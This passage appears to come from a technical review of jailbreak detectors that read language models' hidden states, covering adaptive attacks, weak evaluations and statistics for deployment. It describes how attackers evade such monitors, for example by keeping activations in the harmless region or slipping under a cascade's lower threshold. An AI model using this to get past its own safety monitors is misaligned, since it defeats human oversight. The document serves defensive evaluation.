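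| Attack | What the attacker needs | Llama-2, static | Llama-2, adaptive | Vicuna, static | Vicuna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | The model's answers | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | The model's answers | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | The model's weights and details of Gradient Cuff | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

With 100 prompts per attack, most of these figures have a standard error of 2 to 5 percentage points. Only the change for PAIR on Vicuna is clearly larger than that, with refusals falling by almost half. Gradient Cuff resisted the adaptive suffix attack on both models.

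These figures include the model's own refusals, so they are not comparable with the TPRs for the other detectors. Subtracting a figure from 100% already gives a rate for the whole system, and multiplying that rate by an ASR would count the refusals twice. For adaptive PAIR on Vicuna, the subtraction gives 64.4%, but this is not a joint evasion rate, because every answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success. For the static attacks on Vicuna, the success rate was about half as high when GPT-4 judged the answers as when success meant the absence of a refusal phrase. If the same were true of adaptive PAIR, about a third of its prompts would have obtained harmful help.

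Hu and colleagues also examined why the suffix attack failed. The attack reduced the size of the estimated gradient, which Gradient Cuff's second stage measures, but the median stayed well above the detector's threshold. It fell from 876 to 636 on Vicuna, where the threshold was 131, and from 1,013 to 930 on Llama-2, where the threshold was 429. The researchers suggest that the adapted search is much harder to complete than the original. The failure could mean that the detector is difficult to evade with a suffix, or that this particular search was not good enough.

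### When an attack fails

Research on image classifiers gives good reason to suspect that an attack designed against the detector would work. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker designs to make a classifier err, usually an image with changes too small to notice. Researchers proposed many ways to resist or detect such images, but later attacks defeated most of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports successful attacks on all ten detectors it examined. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference worked only by making gradients less useful to the attacker, and no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

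In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that such tests must be carefully tuned to each defence and can't be automated. Defences for language models have also failed against adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success above 90% against most of 12 recent defences, the majority of which had originally reported rates near zero.

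A theoretical result suggests why many of the claims about image detectors were too good to be true. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a classifier that may reject an image instead of labelling it. Suppose it labels a clean image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance ε of x. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and is right for every image within ε/2 of x:

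1. Given an altered image within ε/2 of x, run the original classifier. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of the altered image for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search in step 2 can always find an image, because x itself is within ε/2 and the original classifier accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. The search may take impossibly long, which makes the construction impractical, but it lets researchers compare detectors with ordinary robust classifiers, which they understand better. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detection claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

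The proof works for any measure of distance, but it is hard to apply to harmful prompts because it needs a distance within which the correct label stays the same, and changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. The theorem therefore does not show that robust detection of harmful prompts is impossible. Its practical use is as a reason to check what a surprising claim would imply elsewhere.

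Evaluators can also test the attack itself. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) modify a defence so that a successful attack is known to exist, then run the original evaluation on it. If the attack fails on the modified defence, its failure against the real one is weak evidence of robustness. In one case, the original attack succeeded on the modified defence only 4% of the time. After they corrected an error in the evaluation code and allowed a longer search, the attack succeeded on the modified defence every time, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from about 60% to 1% or less.

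Two tests check attacks on defences that include a detector. The first plants an input that fools the classifier and that the detector accepts. The second reverses the detector's verdict, so the attack must find an input that the detector would normally flag. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one test but is unlikely to pass both.

One of the detectors that Zimmermann and colleagues examined used a classifier's internal activations, much as a probe does. Its developers had tested it with an attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. That attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests, where a pass requires 0.95. An attack designed to evade the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%. Eleven of the thirteen published evaluations they examined failed the test. The other two passed despite being flawed, so a pass is necessary but doesn't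 prove that an attack is strong.

Carlini and colleagues recommend several simpler checks. They wrote them mainly for image classifiers, but most carry over to prompt detectors:

| Check | Sign of a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Double the number of search steps | The success rate is still rising |
| Relax the limits on the attacker | The success rate falls |
| Compare attackers with different access | The one with the model's weights does worse than the one who sees only its answers |
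| Remove the defence | The attack still fails |
| Try a new attack on a defence with known weaknesses | The attack fails there too |

For a detector with a threshold, the evaluator can combine two of these by raising the threshold in steps. The joint evasion rate should climb until the detector flags nothing, at which point it should equal the ASR with the detector off. If it doesn't, either the attack or the measurement is faulty.

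Gradient Cuff's results on Vicuna show the third sign. The suffix attack, which uses the model's weights, got 12.0% of prompts past the system, while PAIR, which uses only the model's answers, got 64.4% past it. The two attacks work differently, so this doesn't prove that the suffix search was faulty. But an attacker with the weights can also use PAIR, so the 88.0% refusal rate for suffixes overstates how well Gradient Cuff withstands an attacker with full access. The PAIR result implies that the refusal rate against such an attacker is at most about 36%.

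It could be lower still, because a real attacker can try several attacks on the same request. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each example by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each evade a detector on 30 of 100 requests, with no overlap, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%, although each attack's reported rate is only 30%. Hu and colleagues built their attacks from the same 100 harmful instructions and report an average for each attack. On Vicuna, 64.4% of the adaptive PAIR prompts, 43.8% of the TAP prompts and 12.0% of the GCG prompts were not refused. At least one of the three attacks could therefore have avoided refusal on anywhere from 64% to 100% of the instructions.

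## Detectors that combine many layers or read the response

To evade a detector that reads a single layer, an attacker only has to make the input look normal at that layer. JBShield reads each of its two concepts from one layer. The attack success rate against it was originally reported as 0%, but Derya and Sunar (2026) measured an average of 46.2% under adaptive attacks in *Revisiting JBShield*. Some newer detectors try to make evasion harder by checking many of the model's layers as it processes the prompt, while others continue checking as the model writes its answer.

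### The argument from consistency across layers

To answer a harmful request, a model has to represent its content, so signs of that content should remain in the hidden states. A jailbreak also has to interrupt whatever normally leads from that content to a refusal. A successful jailbreak should therefore produce an unusual combination, with some layers resembling those for a harmful request and others resembling those for a harmless one. A detector that models normal hidden states at many layers can look for such combinations. To evade it, an attacker has to make all of those layers look normal and still get an answer.

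Detectors that use only one token position seem to miss a lot. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), probes on the prompt's final token caught 96% to 100% of plain requests from HarmBench. They also caught most plain requests from SorryBench, another collection, but missed a substantial share of those same requests when they were placed inside jailbreak templates.

Some evidence suggests that signs of harm survive elsewhere. Yin and colleagues found attention heads that responded to harm during successful jailbreaks. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the fourth layer of Llama-3 8B for values that differ between harmless and harmful prompts but stay about the same when a jailbreak template surrounds the harmful prompt. Many of the intermediate values that the layer computes before its output separated harmless from harmful prompts by more than one standard deviation, while jailbreaks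 stayed within one standard deviation of the harmful prompts. They had picked the 200 values with the largest such gap, which exaggerates the separation. But the same selection found no comparable values in the hidden states, so the difference between intermediate values and hidden states is probably real.

Findings differ on which layers carry the strongest signal. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences between kinds of prompt at the third and fourth layers. In both Llama-2 and Llama-3, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues got better detection from the upper half of the layers than from the lower half, and the best detection from all the layers together. A developer can't be sure in advance which layers matter, which is a reason to use many.

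The argument's weakest premise is that every jailbreak has to override a refusal. Karne's indirect requests got harmful answers partly because the harm signal was weaker. If the model never represents a request as harmful, there is no refusal to override, and the hidden states may look much like those for a harmless request at every layer. The argument therefore works better for attacks that wrap an openly harmful request in something else, and less well for attacks that reword the request.

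Adding more measurements also doesn't by itself make a detector robust. Derya and Sunar point out that attackers have already beaten detectors that used thousands of hidden-state entries. Suppose an attacker can append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, about the size of Llama-3's, which gives roughly 10¹⁰² possible suffixes. If a detector makes 15 independent checks, and only one suffix in ten passes each check, about 10⁸⁷ suffixes still pass all of them. The attack succeeds if at least one of these also obtains harmful help and the attacker can find it. Real checks are not independent, because each layer builds on the one before, so 15 measurements may amount to only a few independent ones.

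### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar's own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), makes 15 measurements. It uses layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3 8B. At each layer l it computes a refusal direction r_l from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It compares this direction with the hidden state h of each of the prompt's last five tokens:

F(l, p) = cos(r_l, h_{l,p}), for three layers l and five token positions p.

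The 15 similarities form a vector f, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint. RTV then asks how unusual the fingerprint is, using the *Mahalanobis distance*

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

Here μ is the average fingerprint of a set of calibration prompts. The matrix Σ records how much each similarity varies among those prompts and which similarities tend to rise and fall together.

A version with two similarities shows why this differs from ordinary distance. Suppose both average 0.2 on harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8. If z₁ and z₂ are a new prompt's deviations from the average, in standard deviations, the formula becomes

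d² = (z₁² − 1.6 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.36.

A prompt with similarities (0.3, 0.3) has deviations (1, 1) and a distance of about 1.05. A prompt with (0.3, 0.1) has deviations (1, −1) and a distance of about 3.16. Both are equally far from the average in Euclidean distance, and neither has an unusual value at either layer. The second prompt's distance is three times as large because the two similarities normally rise and fall together, but here one is above average and the other is below.

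RTV measures a prompt's distance to the harmless calibration prompts and to the plain harmful ones, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold. It deliberately lets plain harmful requests through and leaves them to the model's refusal training. The threshold is meant to flag 5% of the two groups combined. In the test, it flagged 7 of 100 harmless prompts and 3 of 100 plain harmful ones.

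Derya and Sunar first tested RTV on the 164 prompts they had made to get past JBShield. The AUROC was 0.99, and RTV caught all 164 at an FPR of 5% and 81% of them at 1%. These prompts were static attacks as far as RTV was concerned, and Derya and Sunar had designed it after studying them. They also ran nine published kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts each:

| Attack | JBShield's accuracy | RTV's accuracy |
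|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 91% | 96% |
| Five other attacks | 97% to 100% | 100% |

RTV did well on most of the attacks without any examples of them for calibration, whereas JBShield had 30 of each. RTV's worst results were on PAIR and AutoDAN, which both produce readable text. The PAIR result fits the doubt about whether every jailbreak has to override a refusal, because PAIR rewords the request.

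The extra layers contributed little in these tests. On the prompts made for JBShield, layer 18 alone gave an AUROC of 0.992 and caught 97.6%. Three layers gave 0.995 and caught all of them, and five layers did no better. Extra tokens helped more. With three layers, detection rose from 92.7% using the last token alone to 100% using the last five. But the extra layers are meant to stop attackers who adapt to the detector, and static prompts can't test that. Derya and Sunar did not run a direct test, which would attack one-layer and three-layer versions of RTV with the same effort.

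### RTV under adaptive attack

Derya and Sunar gave an attacker full knowledge of the model and of RTV, including its threshold, and up to 600 search steps per request. The better of two attacks both got harmful help and avoided being flagged on 7 of 100 requests, a joint evasion rate of 7%. With only 100 requests, the true rate for this attack could plausibly be between 3% and 14%.

The search averaged 514.5 steps per request, 13 times the average of 39.6 for the attack on JBShield. Most of the increase came from failed searches that used up their budget. Successful searches averaged 181 steps, less than five times as many as against JBShield.

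There are several reasons not to treat 7% as a limit on what an attacker could achieve. One is that the formulas printed for the adaptive attacks do not match the description in the text and, taken literally, would make prompts easier for RTV to detect. If the code matches the printed formulas, the search was steering prompts toward detection, but if the error is only in the printing, the result may stand.

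RTV also missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, and an attacker with full access could use PAIR too. Derya and Sunar don't report how many of the missed prompts obtained harmful help. If more than one in six did, PAIR's joint evasion rate was above 7% even without any adaptation to RTV.

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV resists attack because the attacker's goals conflict. They say that suppressing refusal moves a prompt one way along the refusal direction, while looking harmless requires moving it the other way. This is hard to accept, because models don't usually refuse harmless prompts, so a prompt that moves away from refusal should, if anything, look more harmless along that direction. The explanation may rest on a reversed sign. By definition, the refusal direction points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, so harmful prompts should have higher similarities to it. But in the published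 averages at layer 18, harmless prompts have positive similarities and harmful prompts have negative ones.

All of these tests used one model, and the choice of layers is specific to it.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector they compared with GradSafe, HiddenDetect and others. It ignores the actual distances between hidden states and keeps only their order. MTK stores the last-token hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts at every layer. When a new prompt arrives, MTK does the following:

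1. At each layer, it sorts the 1,600 stored prompts from nearest to farthest.
2. It finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their positions in that order.
3. It joins the averages from all layers into a sequence, which has 32 numbers for Llama-2 7B.
4. It scores how unusual the sequence is compared with those of harmless prompts.

Suppose there were only eight stored prompts, and at some layer the order from nearest to farthest was malicious, malicious, harmless, malicious, harmless, harmless, malicious, harmless. With two neighbours instead of ten, the score for that layer is 4, the average of the positions of the two nearest harmless prompts (3 and 5). With ten neighbours, the lowest possible score is 5.5, when the ten nearest prompts are all harmless. An ordinary request should stay close to that minimum at every layer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks tended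 to move back and forth between malicious and harmless neighbours across layers.

MTK's last step is an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the data at random values. An unusual sequence ends up alone after only a few splits. MTK trains the forest on harmless sequences, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

Averaged over ten static attacks, MTK's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. On Llama-2 it caught 95% of static suffixes while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of pseudo-malicious ones. In a separate test on suffixes, it caught 93% of them at an FPR of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%, so an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would lose most of the benefit.

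Some of MTK's stored prompts come from the same datasets as the test prompts, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say the two sets come from different ones. A quarter of the stored harmless prompts are pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied the pseudo-malicious test prompts. Another 100 stored prompts come from AdvBench, the source of the requests inside the test jailbreaks. The two sets do not necessarily share prompts, but their shared sources make the test easier than one using only unfamiliar datasets. When the researchers drew the stored prompts from different pairs of one harmless and one malicious dataset, AUROC on Llama-2 averaged 0.88.

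### Rare evasions or a poor search

Under adaptive attack, MTK's TPR was 0.76 on Llama-2 and 0.85 on Vicuna, far above the results for the four detectors that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked in the same study. The attacks worked on the models 72% and 88% of the time, respectively, counting both those MTK flagged and those it missed. The joint evasion rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 24% on Llama-2 and from 3% to 15% on Vicuna. The published figures of 17% and 13% again rest on the assumption that success and detection are independent.

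These results could mean that few prompts both evade MTK and obtain harmful help, or that such prompts are common but the search was bad at finding them. The second possibility is serious because MTK's score is hard to optimize with gradients. A small change to a hidden state usually leaves the order of the stored prompts unchanged, so the score stays the same and its derivative is zero. When two stored prompts swap places, the score jumps. Such a score gives a gradient-based search no guidance, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had the search optimize three smoother substitutes.

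The substitutes do not seem to have followed the real score closely. If they had, the TPR should have dropped as the attacker put more weight on evasion and less on getting an answer. With the version the researchers consider strongest, the TPR varied between 71% and 95% across nine settings, with no clear trend. With another version, it rose from 75% to 100% as the weight on evasion increased, and the attacks almost stopped working on the model. The remaining version produced the lowest TPR in any setting, 29%, but only 21% of those attacks obtained harmful help.

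The sample may also have been small. The main comparison is supposed to use 500 attacks per detector. But 16 of the 19 detection rates below 100% in these tests, including the headline 0.76, are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, which would be expected with about 21 prompts per setting. If 0.76 means 16 out of 21, the true rate could be from about 55% to 89%.

The evidence therefore shows that MTK is hard to evade with this kind of search, but not how common evasions are. A better test would add attacks that need only the detector's score, since these don't depend on derivatives. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts at every layer. The adaptive results for MTK and RTV, like JBShield's 0%, come from the detectors' own developers.

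### What the answer adds

A disguised request may look harmless, but a useful answer to it has to contain the harmful content in some form. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, measured the change token by token. They fitted one region of hidden states to harmless instructions and another to malicious ones, and scored each token by

P_t = (distance to the harmless region) − (distance to the malicious region),

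using squared Mahalanobis distances. A high score means that the hidden state is closer to the malicious region. At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks often overlapped with harmless requests. As the model answered, their scores moved towards the malicious region, while those for harmless answers did not.

TrajGuard, the resulting detector, does this at eight layers. It averages the scores over the latest eight tokens, smooths them, and pauses generation if three scores in a row are above the threshold. The model itself then classifies the exchange as harmful or safe from the text. If the classification is "safe", generation resumes and the accumulated score is reset to a safe level. Across 12 kinds of attack and four models, Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95%, with an FPR below 1.5% and a delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token.

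That performance is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how accurate the hidden-state score is alone. The second check may keep the FPR low, but the final decision then comes from the model that has just complied with the jailbreak. If the model wrongly classifies an answer as safe, the reset delays the next alarm.

Checking during the answer may also be more accurate than checking afterwards. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a system that computes a loss at a random 20% of the steps, using a copy of the model with extra safety training, and stops the answer if the loss is low. This worked substantially better than the same check on the finished answer. Because the steps are chosen at random, a given run of ten tokens has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of containing no check.

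Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks for the answer and fill them in over several passes. *Beyond the Prompt* found that the hidden states at these blanks, before any are filled in, carry information about safety that complements the hidden states of the prompt. Most chatbots have no such blanks because they write one token at a time, so a detector that reads the response has to wait for at least part of it.

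### A response-time probe whose results no longer stand

In a *prefilling attack*, the user writes the first words of the model's answer, which some programming interfaces allow. This can lead the model to comply with a harmful request. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a linear probe to detect these attacks. The probe scores the average of one layer's hidden states over the first five tokens the model generates, and stops the answer if the score is too high.

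The first version, from June 2026, reported that the probe reduced the success rate of 40 static prefilling attacks to 0% on each of seven models. Attacks tuned against the probe were much more effective. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 65% of them, and 30% still succeeded with the probe on. On Mistral-7B, it caught none. The probe flagged none of 50 harmless prompts in one test but every harmless example in another. A companion probe that reads the prompt had an FPR of 14% to 22%.

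In a revised version dated 10 November 2026, Mitra states that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported. This applies to both the failures and the successes, so none of these figures can be used as evidence about response-time probes.

Mitra's theoretical result is unaffected. It concerns defences that act only when the hidden state at one layer falls outside a region typical of harmless text. Whether such a defence checks the prompt or every token of the answer, it can't react to an attack that keeps the hidden state inside that region. This follows almost directly from how the defence works. The result doesn't establish that such attacks exist for a given model, or that anyone can find them. The same reasoning applies to a region defined over many layers, though the attacker then has more conditions to meet.

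### Harm before the detector reacts

A detector that relies on evidence in the answer may let some harmful text through first. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the average jailbreak on Llama-2 7B looked safe for more than 37 tokens before its score worsened, while on Vicuna-7B the change was almost immediate. TrajGuard then needs three high scores in a row before it pauses the model.

The number of tokens between the first harmful content and the stop is a more relevant measure of harm than these delays. An answer may open with a few sentences of introduction, so its first 37 tokens could contain nothing useful to an attacker. It may also give a short harmful answer, such as a single name or quantity, well before the detector reacts. An evaluator can count the tokens that matter only by marking where the harmful content begins.

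A service can reduce the exposure by showing the answer slightly late. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back the latest 40 tokens delays the visible text by 0.8 seconds. The user sees nothing harmful as long as the detector reacts within 40 tokens of the first harmful one. If the model can run commands or send messages, its actions may be impossible to undo, so the software around it would have to hold each action until the detector has scored the whole instruction.

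## Evidence needed before a detector is relied on

The evidence an operator needs depends on what happens after the detector flags a prompt and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. For example, a detector that flags 1% of harmless prompts may be useless for refusing requests but good enough for selecting which to check again.

### The cost of each kind of error

Let π be the share of prompts that are harmful, C_m the cost of missing one, and C_f the cost of flagging a harmless one. Per prompt, a detector avoids harm worth π·TPR·C_m and causes false alarms that cost (1 − π)·FPR·C_f. Leaving aside its running cost, it is worth using if

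C_m / C_f > (1 − π)·FPR / (π·TPR).

If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% raises 111 false flags for each correct one. If every flag leads to a refusal, the detector is worth using only if missing a harmful prompt is at least 111 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If a flag only triggers an accurate second check, and running that check is a thousandth as bad as a wrong refusal, the detector is worth using even if a miss is only a ninth as bad as a wrong refusal.

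Published weights on error rates can be misleading about the relative seriousness of individual errors, because harmless prompts are far more common than harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by giving the FPR on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, those weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

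The TPR in the formula has to be the one for the prompts that the detector will actually meet, including adaptive attacks.

### Three ways to use a flag

A detector that blocks requests on its own needs the strongest evidence, because nothing corrects its mistakes. A detector that sends uncertain cases to a stronger classifier can tolerate many more false alarms, but the stronger classifier never receives the attacks that the detector misses. If the detector forwards 90% of attacks and the second classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5% of all attacks, and even a perfect second classifier would raise that only to 90%.

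A detector that selects records for later review doesn't stop the first harmful answer. It can still lead to a closed account, and repeated misuse gives it several chances to flag the user. With a TPR of 50%, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of five harmful requests if its errors are independent. They often won't be, since a user who finds wording that evades the detector will probably reuse it.

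| Evidence | Blocking alone | Sending cases to a stronger classifier | Selecting records for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harmless traffic | FPR at the live threshold | Share of traffic sent on, and FPR of both stages together | Flags per day, compared with what reviewers can read |
| Held-out sources | TPR and FPR for each source | Share of each source's attacks that reach the second stage | Share of each source's harmful records that reach a reviewer |
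| Changes that keep the meaning | Worst-case TPR over several versions of each request | Worst-case TPR of the first stage and of the whole cascade | Average TPR, and whether the same users keep escaping |
| Outside adaptive testing | Joint evasion rate for attackers who know the detector | Joint evasion rate for attackers who target either stage | Whether an informed user can stay out of the queue over many requests |
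| The complete system | Harmful answers that reach the user | The same, including when the second stage is slow or fails | Time from the harmful request to a reviewer's action |

### What a test of a given size can show

If a detector flags a share p of n independent harmless prompts, the standard error of that share is

√[p(1 − p) / n].

A false positive rate (FPR) of 5% measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%, so chance could account for most of the spread in FPR that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found on new prompts.

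Measuring the false positive rate (FPR) at a strict threshold takes a much larger sample. To measure an FPR to within about a fifth of its value (one standard error), an operator needs enough harmless prompts to expect about 25 false alarms. That means 500 prompts at an FPR of 5%, 2,500 at 1% and 25,000 at 0.1%.

A test with no errors at all gives an upper bound. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound,

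p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 0.1%. A service that receives a million prompts a day could still have up to about 1,000 false alarms.

The 3,000 prompts must also be independent. Suppose they come from 300 users who each sent ten, and scores from the same user have a correlation ρ of 0.5. A common approximation for the effective sample size, with m prompts per user, is

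n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545.

The bound is then nearer 0.55%. Large attack collections have the same problem. Kramár and colleagues' 17,108 test jailbreaks come from applying a list of published methods to at most 918 harmful requests, so they contain far less information than 17,108 unrelated attacks would.

Zero successes in 200 attacks gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the success rate per attack. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. To lower the bound on that chance to 5%, the evaluator would need about 5,800 attacks without a success.

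Even then, the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test attacks, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes method.

Misses are particularly hard to measure in a review system. Suppose 100 of a million records are harmful and the detector flags 50 of them. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged records would contain 0.15 harmful ones on average, so reviewers would probably find none. With 95% confidence, that result would put the harmful share of unflagged records below about 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 harmful records. A better test is to plant known harmful records in the traffic and count how many reach a reviewer.

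### Testing the whole system

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on systems that can filter both the prompt and the answer. It used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Nearly every kind of attack was detectable by at least one filter. An operator who blocks whatever any filter flags gets that protection, but also every filter's false alarms.

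GradSafe was applied only to prompts, and its results depended heavily on the attack. On five open models, it flagged 91% to 97% of the prompts from AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write readable suffixes. It flagged none from CodeChameleon, which presents requests as programming tasks and succeeded on 12% to 44% of the harmful requests, depending on the model.

The results also conflict with earlier ones. Xin and colleagues report that GradSafe detected 79% of PAIR attack prompts on Vicuna-7B and 91% on Mistral-7B, while Farzam and colleagues reported accuracies of 3% and 5%. The gap could be due to different thresholds, model versions or attack prompts, or to computing the gradients on a different model from the one under attack. An operator can't settle this from the published figures and would have to test the exact configuration in use.

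Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can also work as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier is. Testing a probe on stored hidden states can't reveal such bugs, so the final test has to use the same interface as users.

### Gemini's probes

Google has used Kramár and colleagues' findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in versions of Gemini open to the public. The paper gives no error rates from that deployment, so the evidence comes from offline tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the results for the ten-token attention probe that the researchers selected for further study, and for Flash reading the text:

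| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all nine test sets | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, so a similar weighted error is impressive. But the average hides the probe's worst result, which is that it missed more than two fifths of the rewritten attacks. (Applying the published weights to the published error rates gives about 4.2% and 3.1%, so the paper must have combined the test sets in some other way. Flash comes out ahead either way.)

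The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below a threshold τ₁, and as an attack if the score is at or above a higher threshold τ₂. Flash classifies the prompts that score in between. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, a prompt that scores 0.5 would go to Flash, while one that scores 0.1 would pass without a second check.

A cascade that sent 8% of inputs to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy, because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also used the test results to find the best share of inputs to defer, which makes that setting look slightly better than it would on new data. The intervals for probes cover only the variation between training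 runs, not the uncertainty from a finite test set.

Each threshold needs its own evidence. The probe blocks prompts that score above τ₂ without consulting Flash, so its false positive rate there has to meet the standard for a detector that blocks on its own. It also allows prompts that score below τ₁ without consulting Flash, so an attacker who can push a prompt's score below τ₁ bypasses Flash. The cascade's better average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it withstands attacks on the probe.

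Kramár and colleagues also built an automated red team, in which a language model made ten attack attempts on each of 100 harmful requests. They repeated the whole process 20 times. After each attempt, the model received feedback on whether the prompt had passed the monitor and whether Gemini had given harmful help. An attempt counted as a success only if both happened. An automated judge checked for harm by comparing Gemini's answer with the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

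Ten attempts with feedback succeeded less often than ten independent first attempts would have. The shortfall seems to come from the attacker rather than the defence, since a more capable model or a person might make better use of the feedback. An automated search for better instructions then raised the attacker's success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every request had a 26% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some requests are harder than others.

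The evaluation code also needed testing. In early runs, the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack, so the search produced prompts long enough to crash the servers.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They present the probes as a supplement that takes little compute, to be used alongside other measures, including some that act on users' accounts. Their evidence supports that use, but not relying on the probes alone to stop a determined attacker.

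### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues' system at Anthropic covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that uses the hidden states from every layer of Claude and runs throughout the answer. In training, the probe averages its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned text classifier examines the exchange, and the final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Unlike in Gemini's cascade, the probe can never block an exchange alone.

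Combining a probe with a text classifier helps because they make different mistakes. The researchers tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose earlier attacks were not in the training data. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's scores than a second text classifier's did, and the combination of probe and classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone. However, the attacks were static, and the researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the test set, so the measured gain is somewhat inflated. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

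Since nearly all live traffic is harmless, the complete system's false positive rate can't be much higher than the 0.05% of exchanges it flagged. The second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe sent it. Gemini's probe had a false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding requests, but this isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% figure, because ordinary programming looks more like a cyberattack than ordinary conversation looks like weapons development.

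For the red-team tests, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that answered more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The last column adds 95% intervals, on the assumption that discoveries are independent and occur at a constant rate:

| System | Computing cost | Live traffic flagged | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
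|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

The final system had the lowest discovery rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the first system, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests. The reduction in computation is much better established.

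People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Other attackers might still succeed. The bounty programme for the third system in the table also found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

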